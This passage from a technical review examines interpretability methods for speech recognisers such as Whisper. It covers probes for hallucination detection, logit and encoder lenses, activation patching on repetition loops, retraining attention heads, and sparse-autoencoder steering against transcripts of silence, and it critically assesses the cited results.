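Jasiński, Barański and colleagues avoided several of these problems in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026). They used 3,611 Whisper Large v3 transcripts of company earnings calls, of which people had marked 858 as containing hallucinations. While tuning their detectors, they kept each speaker's recordings together so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising voices.

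Linear probes on the decoder detected hallucinations with an AUC of 81% to 82%, where guessing would give 50%. Layers 14 to 16 gave the best results, and the first and last few layers did worse. Averaging the activations over the whole transcript worked better than taking their highest values, so a hallucination seems to shift the activations throughout the transcript instead of causing a brief spike. Aparin and colleagues found similar information in the encoder, where a linear classifier could separate hallucinated from other outputs, most easily in the deeper layers.

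Jasiński and colleagues then replaced the linear probe with a small recurrent network that reads the decoder's activations token by token. The table compares its F1 score with those of other detectors.

| Detector | Needs the correct transcript | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's own confidence values | No | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, a language model | No | 32.8% |
| Features of the text, such as characters per second | No | 37.7% |
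| Decoder activations | No | 62.1% |
| Features of the text, including its errors | Yes | 62.8% |

Among the first four rows, the activations clearly score highest. This is the fair comparison, since a clinic that already had correct transcripts wouldn't need a detector. The paper also states that the activations beat the last row, citing an F1 of 65.5%, but that figure matches the cross-validation runs. On the test set, the two score about the same.

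With an F1 of 62.1%, the detector found 67% of the hallucinations, but 42% of its warnings were false. On recordings longer than eight seconds, it found 75%. About 12% of hallucinations were missed by all three of this detector, the language model and the text-based classifier. Nearly all of these were single small words such as "was", which are generally less dangerous than an invented drug, although an added "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

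The study also suggests a probe that had learned stock phrases would fail on conversations. A detector that only searched for Whisper's known stock phrases had an AUC of 53.8% on these recordings, barely better than chance.

### What the probe learned by itself

A probe can reach a high score through its own training even if the layer contains little relevant information. In the LibriSpeech test, the probe had more than a thousand weights and probably 210 training examples. It could therefore separate almost any set of labels, including random ones, and its training accuracy was 100% in several layers. Only the test score is informative, and even that can mislead when the same speakers appear in the training and test sets.

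Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for text models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task keeps the activations but replaces the labels with random ones, for example by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, writes as

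selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

To check the bad-transcript probe, an investigator could randomly label each of the 40 readers "good" or "bad", train the probe on some of each reader's recordings and test it on the rest. If it labelled 70% of the test recordings correctly, it must have learned to recognise voices, and the selectivity of the original result would be only about 23 points.

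Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for identifying parts of speech were more selective than larger probes of similar accuracy. This is a good reason to start with a linear probe, although it will miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

Control tasks can also mislead, because a probe may solve them using information that the activations really contain. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74% with random parts of speech, only 20 points below its score with the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, yet comparisons with randomly initialised models had suggested the opposite. The random labels were assigned by word, and good activations identify the word, so a probe could use that information to predict the labels. Similarly, Whisper's encoder probably does carry information about who is speaking, so a high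 score on the 40-reader control would show that the original test was badly designed, but not that the probe was reporting information the encoder lacks.

### What the recogniser uses

Even a reliable probing result doesn't show that the recogniser uses the information the probe found. An encoder's vectors might contain traces of a refrigerator's hum because the hum was in the recording, while the decoder gives those traces almost no weight. One test is to remove the information from the vectors and see whether the transcripts get worse.

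In *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024) shifted the activations after every layer of two CTC recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, so that the averages for men and women became identical. After this change, a linear probe can no longer tell the two groups apart.

| Recogniser and test | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, LibriSpeech | 2.76% | 2.77% |
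| wav2vec 2.0, TIMIT | 23.96% | 24.18% |
| HuBERT, LibriSpeech | 2.07% | 2.90% |
| HuBERT, TIMIT | 19.23% | 21.57% |

Gender was easy to decode from wav2vec 2.0's activations, but removing it hardly affected speech recognition. Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect as minimal for both models, but HuBERT made 40% more errors on LibriSpeech after the removal. HuBERT may rely on information about gender, or the removal may have damaged something else in the same part of its activations. Removing an arbitrary property of the same size would help distinguish between these explanations.

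The removal was also incomplete. In the early layers, a more flexible probe could still detect gender afterwards. The next layer restored most of the gender information in linear form, but none of it returned in the last two layers.

The same study shows why averaging over time can mislead. In the last four layers of both recognisers, probes could detect gender only near the start and end of a recording, where there is often no speech. Elsewhere their accuracy was close to chance. A probe on the time-averaged activations would still detect gender in the layer, even though the positions that produce most of the transcript don't contain it.

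### Earlier work on layers and neurons

Researchers examined speech networks layer by layer before they turned to Whisper. Much of this work concerned wav2vec 2.0 and similar models. The reading list of *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models* includes Prasad and Jyothi's 2020 study of accent information in recognisers and Pasad, Chou and Livescu's 2021 layer-by-layer analysis. Later entries describe probes for phonetic features, word stress and the tones that distinguish words in some languages.

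In the blog post *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (EllenaR, 2023), a researcher named Reid studied single neurons in the smallest Whisper model, which has 39 million parameters. Reid played the model 10,000 two-second clips and listened to those that activated a neuron most. Of the first 50 neurons in one encoder layer, 40 received a label. Most labels were speech sounds such as "m" or "th", and a few were other sounds such as white noise.

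These labels are less exact than they seem. EllenaR listened to clips that activated neurons moderately and found that some neurons also respond to other sounds. EllenaR also acknowledges that the choice of clips may bias the labels.

EllenaR also found that most attention in Whisper's encoder stayed close to the current moment. When it was limited to 75 positions (1.5 seconds) on either side, the transcript of a short clip was still recognisable, though with errors. One or two of the six attention heads in each layer did look further away, so some information travels across the recording. With empty audio, the decoder continued a given word with a likely next one, like a crude language model. Words that sound alike also had similar vectors, with "rug" close to "mug" and "lug". These observations come from one small model and a handful of examples, but the finding about the decoder matters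 for interpreting the output of a lens.

### Turning layers into text

Each decoder layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network multiplies this total by a matrix E to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix earlier:

z = E · r

Here r is the residual stream after some intermediate layer, and z holds the token scores that the model would produce if it stopped there. In the apple sentence, an investigator could see the layer at which "apple" overtakes "ample".

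The saturation layer is the earliest layer at which the top token matches the model's final output and stays the same in all later layers. If "apple" is the top token at layer 12, loses that position at layer 13, and holds it again from layer 25 onward, the saturation layer is 25.

Glazer and colleagues applied the lens to 100 recordings in each of six languages. In both Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, the final token had a low average probability until about layer 20, and the top choice usually stopped changing around layer 25. From that layer on, the other leading candidates also sounded more like the final token. For a word such as "fifty", the lens might show whether "fifteen" was nearly as probable and in which layer it fell behind.

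The early layers are hard to interpret. The probability of Whisper's top token was about 1 at layer 1, fell to almost 0, and rose again near the end. This is probably because E doesn't fit the early layers, since training matched it only to the last one. The high probability at layer 1 therefore isn't good evidence of an early prediction that later layers revise.

In *Behind the Scenes*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) added a classifier for four emotions to Whisper's encoder and applied a logit lens. When they left the encoder unchanged, the layers' agreement with the final answer rose from about layer 23 and then fell. When they adapted the encoder to the task, agreement rose sharply from about layer 27 and became near-perfect. The layer at which an answer seems to appear therefore depends partly on how the model was trained for the task.

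The encoder has no tokens to score, so researchers use the whole decoder as a lens. They stop the encoder early, apply its final normalisation (a rescaling step) and pass the result on:

text at layer i = Decoder(normalise(Encoderᵢ(audio)))

Glazer and colleagues call this the encoder lens and present it as new, but *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) had already applied it to Whisper. In that paper's example, someone says "turning off gadgets that are not in use can save a lot of energy". The first seven layers of the 24-layer Medium model give no text. Layer 10 gives "i am going to talk about the new technology that we have". Layer 15 gives nearly the right sentence, with "not news" for "not in use", and layer 21 corrects it.

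Large v3 behaved similarly on 400 English, Spanish and Chinese recordings. Up to about layer 22, most outputs were empty or just punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, some began correctly and then drifted away from the audio. In one recording, the reader says "Yes, I need repose", but layer 26 gives "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Repetition loops appeared from layer 27 and affected around 60% of recordings, most consistently at layer 30. The last two layers produced normal transcripts. With Qwen2-Audio, the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" appeared in the output for 390 of the 400 recordings, probably memorized from its training data.

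Hallucinations decoded from the encoder's middle layers may occur because the decoder was trained only on the encoder's final output and produces likely text when given anything else. This explanation is simpler than one in which the middle layers hallucinate and the top layers correct them. Langedijk and colleagues warn of this mismatch between what the decoder was trained on and what it receives, which they call representational drift. They also found that a small network trained on logic puzzles still produced correctly formatted answers when they fed its decoder random noise.

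Probes support this explanation, since they could already distinguish accents with 79% accuracy at layer 20, where the lens mostly produced blanks. The layer therefore contained information that the decoder couldn't use. The lens does show how readily Whisper's decoder produces fluent sentences from input it can barely interpret. To learn whether a particular component causes hallucinations or loops, researchers have to change its activations during a normal run, as Glazer and colleagues also did.

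Stopping the encoder early can also have practical uses. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) tested this between layers 24 and 32 on languages that Whisper doesn't officially support, such as Javanese. The hypothesis was that the last layers tie sound too closely to the meanings of languages the model already handles.

### Using a probe as a warning

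Probes appeal to anyone deploying a recogniser mainly because they need little extra computation. Whisper already computes the activations, and a linear probe with two labels adds about 2,600 multiplications per recording, far fewer than masking or gradients need. A transcription service could run a probe on every appointment and ask a person to replay the recordings with high scores.

Most warnings would probably be false. Jasiński and colleagues' results imply that their detector wrongly flags about 9% of transcripts without hallucinations. Koenecke and colleagues confirmed hallucinations in 1.4% of Whisper's segments. At that rate, only about one in ten of the detector's warnings would be right. This is a rough estimate because the two studies defined hallucinations differently, but it shows why a clinic has to measure false alarms on its own audio. The test recordings should come from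 speakers who aren't in the probe's training data, and should include the patients whose speech the recogniser transcribes least accurately.

A probe also works only with the model version that produced its training data. An update changes the activations, so someone has to retrain and retest the probe. With a closed service, the vendor would have to do this, and could return the probe's score with each transcript. A hospital could then check the scores against its own recordings without access to the weights.

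Saving activations for later checks creates a privacy problem because the activations can reveal a speaker's gender, and perhaps their accent, even after a clinic deletes the audio. With only one score per recording, a typist can't know which sentence to check, so a probe for medical transcripts would need training on shorter stretches of text.

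## Finding causes by changing activations

Since a probe can't show that a recogniser uses the information the probe finds, researchers also change activations while the model runs and check whether the transcript changes. In principle, the same technique can trace an error to one layer or attention head.

### Patching and ablation

Activation patching needs two recordings. An investigator runs the model on a reference recording, saves the activations of one component, such as an attention layer, and then runs the model on the recording under study. In the second run, software replaces that component's activations with a mixture:

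ã = (1 − α) · a + α · r

Here a is the component's own activation, r is the one saved from the reference recording, and α sets the strength of the change. If a is (2, 1), r is (0, 3) and α is 0.5, the rest of the network receives (1, 2). If α is 1, it receives (0, 3). Ablation needs no second recording because it sets the activation to zero:

ã = 0

The original run and the run with edited activations use the same recording and weights, so if "fifty" becomes "fifteen", the edit caused the change. But the edited component may have had nothing to do with the original error, since damaging almost any vital component will change the transcript.

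Patching activations in both directions gives stronger evidence than patching in one. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) describes this for models that decode speech from brain activity. Patching activations from speech spoken aloud into a run on imagined speech tests whether decoding improves, and the reverse patch tests whether it gets worse. In a speech recogniser, an investigator could swap one component's activations between a recording transcribed as "fifteen" and one transcribed as "fifty". If that component carries the difference between the words, both transcripts should switch.

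### "White lice" and "white rice"

Glazer and colleagues used patching to find where in a model context overrides sound. They synthesised 700 sentences of the "white lice" kind, each containing an unexpected word that sounds like a more likely one. When a model wrote the likely word, they patched its encoder and decoder components with activations from white noise and checked whether the model then wrote the spoken word.

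| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the likely word instead of the spoken one | 153 of 700 | 251 of 700 |
| Spoken word restored | 136 (89%) | 176 (70%) |
| Restored by patching the encoder | 130 | 171 |
| Restored by patching the decoder | 126 | 147 |

If the second row counts every sentence that either kind of patch restored, then encoder and decoder patches each restored the same 120 of Whisper's 136 sentences, only encoder patches restored another ten, and only decoder patches restored the remaining six.

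Surprisingly, adding noise to the encoder restored "lice". If the encoder represented only sounds and only the decoder used context, the noise should have weakened the evidence for the "l" and made the decoder more likely to write "rice". Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder had already mixed context into its vectors, and that the noise disrupted this. This mechanism is plausible because attention gives every position in the encoder access to the whole sentence.

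Another possible explanation is that the decoder got the misleading context through cross-attention, from the encoder's vectors for other words in the sentence, such as a later "curry". A noise patch might blur those vectors and so remove context that the encoder had never mixed into the vectors for "lice". To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator could replace only the final encoder vectors for "lice" with vectors from the same sound in a neutral sentence. If the model then output "lice" again, the misleading context must have been in the vectors for that word.

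### Many chances to succeed

The 89% figure depends on what counts as restored. The preprint doesn't state the rule, but the most natural reading is that a sentence counts as restored if at least one patch worked. Whisper's encoder has 64 attention and feed-forward blocks and its decoder has 96, so each sentence would have had 160 chances to be restored, before counting patches to single heads. If each patch worked independently 1.4% of the time, about 90% of sentences would count as restored. Patches to the same sentence aren't independent, but the calculation shows that a high total is weak evidence about any one component.

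The selection of sentences adds to the problem because in many of the 153 failures, "rice" probably scored only slightly higher than "lice", so a small disturbance could change the output. The obvious control is to apply the same patches to the other 547 sentences. If noise changed a correct "lice" to "rice" just as often, the results would show that these choices are unstable, not that the encoder is biased toward likely words. Neither the preprint nor its appendix reports such a control, the value of α or the success rate of individual components.

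This also limits the result's practical use, because a transcription service wouldn't know which of the 160 patches to apply unless it already knew the right word.

Another useful control is a patch that should have no effect. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studied how models use intonation and emotion to answer questions about audio, a different task from transcription. Patching one late layer at the answer position changed the output. The same patch in the first layer had almost no effect, so swapping activations didn't change the answer by itself. Patching every position sometimes shifted the answer in the wrong direction.

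### Whether noise is a fair replacement

Research on text models gives reasons to be cautious about using noise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that the effect of noise depends heavily on its strength. With slightly less noise than a well-known study used, the model could still recover the correct answer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that noise and zeros can both push a model away from its natural activations, which would undermine conclusions about what a component does.

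Glazer and colleagues got their reference activations by playing white noise to the model as audio. This is milder than adding random numbers to the activations, because the network really produces the reference activations. But white noise isn't neutral for Whisper, and a mixture of noise and speech activations may be unlike either.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends replacing a word in the input with a closely matched one instead of using noise. With speech, the original and altered recordings also need the same timing, or activations from one word will be patched into another. Synthetic voices make the timing fairly easy to match.

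An average can also be a bad replacement, as Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*. They replaced the output of a transducer's small text-tracking network with its average over four recordings processed together. The test set listed altered versions of the same sentence one after another, so the average still contained the sentence. For recordings with gaps of noise, 93% of the transcripts they sampled stayed on topic, making the small network seem unimportant. After the researchers shuffled the recordings, only 7% stayed on topic.

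### Homophones in French

An earlier study, *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023), gives a different picture of Whisper's encoder. It used French words that sound the same in the singular and plural, such as *livre* (book) and *livres* (books). A recogniser has to get the spelling of these words from a cue word, such as the article *le* or *les*. The researchers selected 1,000 recordings in which all five of their models had transcribed both the homophone and the cue word correctly.

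Researchers silenced a noun's article in the audio and measured how much the model's confidence in the noun fell. Confidence fell sharply in two CTC recognisers, which have no decoder, but hardly changed in the Base, Small and Medium versions of Whisper. Whisper's confidence fell when the researchers left the audio intact and blanked out the written article in the decoder's input.

They also examined the encoder directly with value zeroing. One layer at a time, they zeroed the vectors that attention passes on from the article and measured how much the noun's vector changed. The article contributed strongly in the middle layers of one of the CTC models. In Whisper Medium's encoder, it contributed little more than in an untrained network, apart from a slight rise in a few late layers.

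So encoders can use context, and a CTC encoder has to, because no later component can. Whisper seems to use context mostly in its decoder, which seems to conflict with the claim that contextual errors begin in the encoder. Both findings may be right. Glazer and colleagues used Large v3, a larger model, and Mohebbi and colleagues found that the gap between encoder and decoder in representing singular and plural was smaller in larger Whisper models. In French, the decoder has also already written the article when it reaches the noun, so it has little need for the spoken article.

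An investigator could repeat the French test on the "white lice" sentences by blanking out the written "white" and any other words that suggest "rice" in the decoder's input, while leaving the audio unchanged. If Large v3 still wrote "rice", the misleading context must have come through the encoder.

### Stopping repetition loops

Glazer and colleagues also looked for the source of Whisper's repetition loops, using 102 English and Japanese recordings that tend to trigger them. In each of the decoder's 32 layers, they changed the outputs of cross-attention, self-attention (which draws on the earlier tokens) and the feed-forward block (which processes each position separately). They either replaced the output with activations from a clean recording without repetition or set it to zero.

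Patching cross-attention in layer 23 resolved 76% of the cases, and patching it in layer 18 resolved a further 13%. Changes to self-attention and the feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect. This contrast is the study's best evidence, because a general disturbance should have stopped some loops wherever the researchers applied it.

Targeting a single attention head, number 13 in layer 18, reduced repetition by 78.1%. No whole number of recordings out of 102 gives that percentage, so it may measure something else, such as the amount of repeated text. If it does refer to recordings, a change to either layer must stop most loops, which means the loops have no single source and can be interrupted at any of several points.

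At the start of a loop, the output of cross-attention in layer 18 is strong and then declines, as though the decoder were losing its place in the audio. The output of self-attention stays high throughout. In the appendix, Glazer and colleagues hypothesize that cross-attention triggers the loop and self-attention sustains it, but they illustrate this with only one repetitive sequence.

They apparently chose these components and reported their success on the same 102 recordings. An effect this large is unlikely to be luck, but the preprint reports no test on other audio. The result may not transfer even to other versions of Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* collected clips on which Large v3 looped, and the Turbo version looped on only 17.2% of them. Turbo also has only four decoder layers, so it has no layer 18 or 23 to patch.

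Recognisers also differ in how often they loop. When *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* blanked out 30% of the audio, loops accounted for 86% of the inserted words in Whisper Small, 35% in Whisper Large v3 and 3% in a recogniser built on the language model Qwen3.

The preprint claims that developers could adjust these components "without degrading core performance", but it doesn't report a WER for ordinary speech after the change. A transcript that has stopped looping may still be wrong. People also repeat themselves, and a repair may remove real repetitions. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, one version of Whisper trained partly on audio without speech returned nothing for 58% of clips containing genuine repetition.

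### Retraining heads linked to invented text

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper Large v3 on 8,732 short clips of city noise. The model produced text for 99.97% of them, and for more than half, the text was just "so". The researchers then masked the decoder's self-attention heads to see which ones contributed to this output, and measured how much the masking worsened transcription of ordinary speech.

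Each of the decoder's 32 layers has 20 self-attention heads, and the researchers treated heads with the same number as a unit across all layers. Their three "crazy heads" (1, 6 and 11) are therefore 96 of the decoder's 640 self-attention heads. The numbering is arbitrary, so head 1 in one layer may do a completely different job from head 1 in the next.

These heads were then retrained on 105 hours of audio without speech, with an empty transcript as the correct answer. The last two columns give the word error rate (WER) on the two LibriSpeech test sets.

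| Change to Whisper | Noise clips with any text | WER, "clean" | WER, "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 masked | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Heads 0, 1, 6 and 11 masked | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |
| Whole decoder retrained for 3 epochs | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 retrained for 3 epochs | 69.79% | 2.16% | 4.08% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 retrained for 5 epochs | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |

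Calm-Whisper, the version retrained for five epochs, is a clear practical improvement on this test. The number of clips with more than five invented tokens also fell from 742 to 91.

Wang and colleagues' explanation of the hallucinations is less well supported than their repair. They say that three heads account for over 75% of the hallucinations, but the heads' effects are not additive. Masking heads 1 and 11 together left more hallucinations than masking head 1 alone. They also describe 12 heads as robust because masking any of them raised the hallucination rate, but the rate was already 99.97%, so masking could add only about three more hallucinated clips.

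The success of the retraining doesn't prove that these heads were the cause, either, because Wang and colleagues compared them with the whole decoder, not with three other heads. *The Null Token Knows* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar control on Whisper. Tuning the normalisation layers suppressed text on speech-free audio, but so did tuning a random set of parameters of the same size. Training can evidently teach Whisper to stay silent through many different parts of the network.

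Calm-Whisper's figures may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the heads and tested the result on the same noise clips. Aparin and colleagues point out that the Calm-Whisper researchers tested only Large v3.

A nearly unchanged WER on LibriSpeech doesn't rule out other losses. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* measured how often Whisper recovers phrases such as "thank you for watching" when a synthetic voice really says them. In one typical run, training on a set in which 77% of clips had an empty transcript left the LibriSpeech WER at 3.5%, but phrase recovery fell from 69.8% to 59.4%. Adding recordings of the spoken phrases to the training set raised recovery to 71.6%. Calm-Whisper's training contained no speech, so it may have caused a similar loss, which LibriSpeech's audiobook readings would be unlikely to reveal.

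The loss of real speech can be much larger. Borodin and colleagues retrained only the part of Whisper Small that scores the token for ending a transcript. The model then produced text for 0.2% of clips without speech, down from 96.2%, but it returned an empty transcript for 67.7% of clips with real speech. A clinic would need to test for missed speech before accepting such a repair, especially with quiet or hesitant patients.

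### Damage that doesn't produce hallucinations

Sayed and colleagues tested whether damaging a recogniser reproduces the error they wanted to explain. They skipped one encoder block at a time in two NVIDIA models, a CTC recogniser and a transducer, by passing the block's input on as its output. Skipping any block from 2 to 13 raised the word error rate by at most 7 points, while skipping the last block raised it by about 101 points for the CTC recogniser and 92 for the transducer.

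A language model then judged 354 outputs from these and other changes, and none was a fluent invention. Without their last blocks, the CTC model mostly produced garbled fragments and the transducer produced loops in 98% of cases. Sayed and colleagues conclude that the encoder's last stage is necessary to keep a transcript tied to the audio, but that losing it isn't enough to cause a hallucination. Without the judging step, the rise in WER could easily have been mistaken for evidence of where hallucinations begin.

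Even the role of the last block is less certain than they suggest. When they skip it, the layer that writes the text receives the second-to-last block's output instead of the final block's output it was trained on, so the collapse may come mainly from the same kind of mismatch that affects the encoder lens. Their argument that this layer always receives the final block's output, in the format it was trained on, holds only when they skip an earlier block.

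Investigators would do better to study hallucination with recordings that already trigger it, such as the remark about bread and peanut butter. They would change one component and check whether the invented sentence disappears while the rest of the transcript stays the same.

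## Sparse features and steering

A single neuron or attention head may serve several unrelated functions, so switching it off to stop one error can disrupt something else. When EllenaR labelled neurons in the smallest Whisper model, some also responded to sounds that didn't fit the label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one thing, and an engineer can turn it up or down independently.

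### How an SAE separates mixed signals

The usual explanation for mixed neurons is the superposition hypothesis. Each encoder layer of Whisper Small outputs 768 numbers per position, probably far fewer than the properties of speech, music and noise worth representing. Only a few of these properties occur at any moment, so the network can represent each one as a pattern across many neurons, with the patterns overlapping.

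Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three sounds: laughter as (1, 0), a refrigerator's hum as (0, 1) and the vowel of "apple" as (0.6, 0.8). If the first neuron has the value 0.6, the cause could be quiet laughter or the vowel. The values of both neurons together are usually enough to tell which.

An SAE encodes an activation h as features z, then decodes z into a copy of h:

z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

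ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The function σ sets most features to zero. During training, software adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The squared error keeps the copy accurate, while the sum penalises active features, with λ setting the size of the penalty.

In the two-neuron layer, let h be (1.3, 1.5), and suppose the SAE has learned the three patterns and has no offsets. The encoder multiplies h by each pattern and gets 1.3 for laughter, 1.5 for the hum and 1.98 for the vowel. If σ keeps only the highest value, z is (0, 0, 1.98), so two active neurons become one active feature, the vowel. The copy is 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.19, 1.58), and the squared error is about 0.02.

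The loss does not require features to match human concepts, so researchers have to find out after training what each feature responds to.

### Naming the features

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper Small and of HuBERT, a speech network that learns from unlabelled audio. The activations came from about 2,800 hours of audio, roughly 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds. Each SAE has 6,144 features, eight for each dimension of the layer, and keeps an average of 50 active per position. This limit replaces the sparsity penalty in the loss. They also tried EnCodec, a network that compresses audio, but dropped it because the SAE used about as many features as the layer had dimensions.

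They named features in several ways, including by checking whether a feature's value could separate recordings with a certain label from the rest. A HuBERT feature detected whispering with an F1 of 0.6, and both networks had features for laughter, sighs and sneezes. No single feature reliably detected breathing or animal sounds.

For each feature without a matching label, software extracted the audio where the feature was active and joined it into two-second clips. A captioning model described the clips, and a language model merged the descriptions into one name. This produced names such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping", which the datasets' own labels lacked. But the method gave the name "a man is speaking" to a feature for the syllable "ba", because the captioning model had learned mainly from music and everyday sounds. The method is therefore worst at describing features for speech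 sounds, which matter most for explaining "fifty" and "fifteen".

AudioSAE also labels a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme is present in more than half of the frames that activate the feature. It reports 92% accuracy for these labels in Whisper's last encoder layer and 89% in HuBERT's. A frame counts as correct if any of its active features has the right label, which is lenient when about 50 features are active and English has around 40 phonemes. A test with shuffled labels would show how much of the 92% comes from this rule.

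### Stability across training runs

If a feature reflects something real in the network, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find it too. AudioSAE counts two features as a match if more than half of the frames that activate either one activate both. The table gives the share of HuBERT's 6,144 features with a match in a second SAE, calculated from the paper's counts.

| HuBERT layer | Speech | Everyday sounds | Music |
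|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| 7 | 48% | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% | 55% |
| 12 | 51% | 30% | 37% |

The abstract states that over 50% of features remain consistent across random seeds, but only three of these 15 figures are above 50%. Features that never activated on the test recordings would lower the percentages, so the real stability may be somewhat better. For Whisper, the paper compares an SAE only with an earlier stage of the same training run, so people who steer Whisper with these features can't tell from the paper whether another run would have found them.

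Removing information is harder than finding it. In recordings of five people saying letters of the alphabet, the researchers deleted HuBERT features in order of how well they identified the letter "A". A classifier could no longer recognise "A" after they deleted 1,152 features, or 19%, but it could still recognise the other vowels until more than 27% were gone. The features are therefore partly separate, but "A" is still spread over about a thousand of them rather than represented by one. The researchers note that deleting only tens of features can remove some concepts from text models.

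### Whisper's silence filter

The main practical use of SAE features so far is steering, which means shifting activations while the model runs. For Whisper, the aim has been to stop the model from producing text when a recording contains no speech.

Whisper's software already has a filter for this. The decoder gives a probability p to a special marker meaning "no speech", and the software averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the transcript to get l. By default it discards the text only if

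p > 0.6 and l < −1.0

An average log-probability of −1.0 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* lists a jackhammer recording that Whisper transcribed as "thank you". Suppose the no-speech probability p was 0.8 and each token had a probability of 0.7. The average log-probability l is then about −0.36, which is above −1.0, so the text stays even though the model assigned a low probability to speech.

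AudioSAE tested steering on Whisper Small using p alone. It counted a clip without speech as a false detection when p was below 0.5, and shifted the 100 features that best predicted false detections. The average false detection rate over three collections fell from 37% to 11%, while the WER on LibriSpeech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. A shift three times as strong almost eliminated false detections but raised the WER to 98.4%.

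Some of the improvement came from inserting the SAE. Replacing the original activations with its imperfect copy, without any steering, cut false detections on one collection from 51% to 36%. Compared with an unsteered SAE, steering reduced the average false detection rate by a little over 60%, less than the 70% the paper reports.

### Selecting features and shifting them

Aparin and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the AudioSAE one, developed this approach further on Whisper Small and Large v3. They labelled 61,896 non-speech clips by the full filter rule. A clip counted as a hallucination if it passed the filter, meaning

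p < 0.6 or l > −1.0

For each clip, they averaged each feature's activation over the moments when it was active, then trained a linear classifier to predict the label. The classifier gives feature j a weight βⱼ, which is positive if the feature is associated with hallucination. SAE features were hardly better than ordinary activations for predicting the label. On the test clips, the AUC averaged over layers was 0.80 with SAE features and 0.77 with ordinary activations for Large v3, and 0.74 and 0.76 respectively for Small.

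They then kept the k features with the largest weights, positive or negative. The direction sⱼ is −1 for a kept feature with a positive weight, +1 for one with a negative weight, and 0 for all others. They compared an additive change with a multiplicative one:

z′ⱼ = zⱼ + α · sⱼ · z̄ⱼ

z′ⱼ = zⱼ · α^sⱼ

Here z̄ⱼ is the feature's average value and α is the steering strength. Suppose a feature associated with hallucination averages 0.4 and is now 0.5, while a feature that counteracts hallucination averages 0.2 and is now 0. With α at 3, the additive change moves the first to −0.7 and the second to 0.6. The multiplicative change moves the first to 0.17 and leaves the second at 0. Aparin and colleagues chose the additive change because it can also switch on inactive features. The SAE decodes the shifted features, and the result replaces the layer's activations.

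The −0.7 makes this a strong intervention, because SAEs of this kind seldom if ever produce negative values and the decoder therefore receives input unlike its training data. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found that SAEs gave more precise control over a concept than the original network when they suppressed features only partly. They didn't study speech recognisers, but a gentler shift seems worth testing here.

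The table gives the results on 26,963 non-speech test clips and on real speech. Plain steering, which uses no SAE, adds a multiple of the difference between the average activations of clips that fail the filter and clips that pass. The Chinese column gives the character error rate, the equivalent of WER for a language written without spaces.

| Model and change | Non-speech clips passing the filter | WER, LibriSpeech "clean" | WER, LibriSpeech "other" | Chinese error rate (FLEURS) |
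|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unchanged | 72.63% | 3.50% | 10.28% | 21.96% |
| Small, 25 features in the last layer | 14.11% | 4.45% | 11.34% | 79.01% |
| Large v3, unchanged | 86.88% | 2.11% | 4.02% | 9.29% |
| Large v3, plain steering in the last layer | 82.37% | 4.11% | 6.73% | 5.62% |
| Large v3, 10 features in the last layer | 29.03% | 2.38% | 4.87% | 42.87% |
| Large v3, 10 features in each of layers 26 and 32 | 27.33% | 3.70% | 7.58% | 59.92% |

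The effect on the filter is large, and much larger than with plain steering. The abstract's figure for Large v3, 27.33%, comes from steering two layers. Steering only the last layer does almost as well on noise and makes about a third fewer errors on English, so a developer would probably prefer it.

At the setting Aparin and colleagues selected, SAE steering raised Whisper Small's word error rate (WER) on all three English test sets. On FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud in many languages, it rose from 9.60% to 12.38%. However, they describe the increase in WER as small and write that steering consistently improved Small on English.

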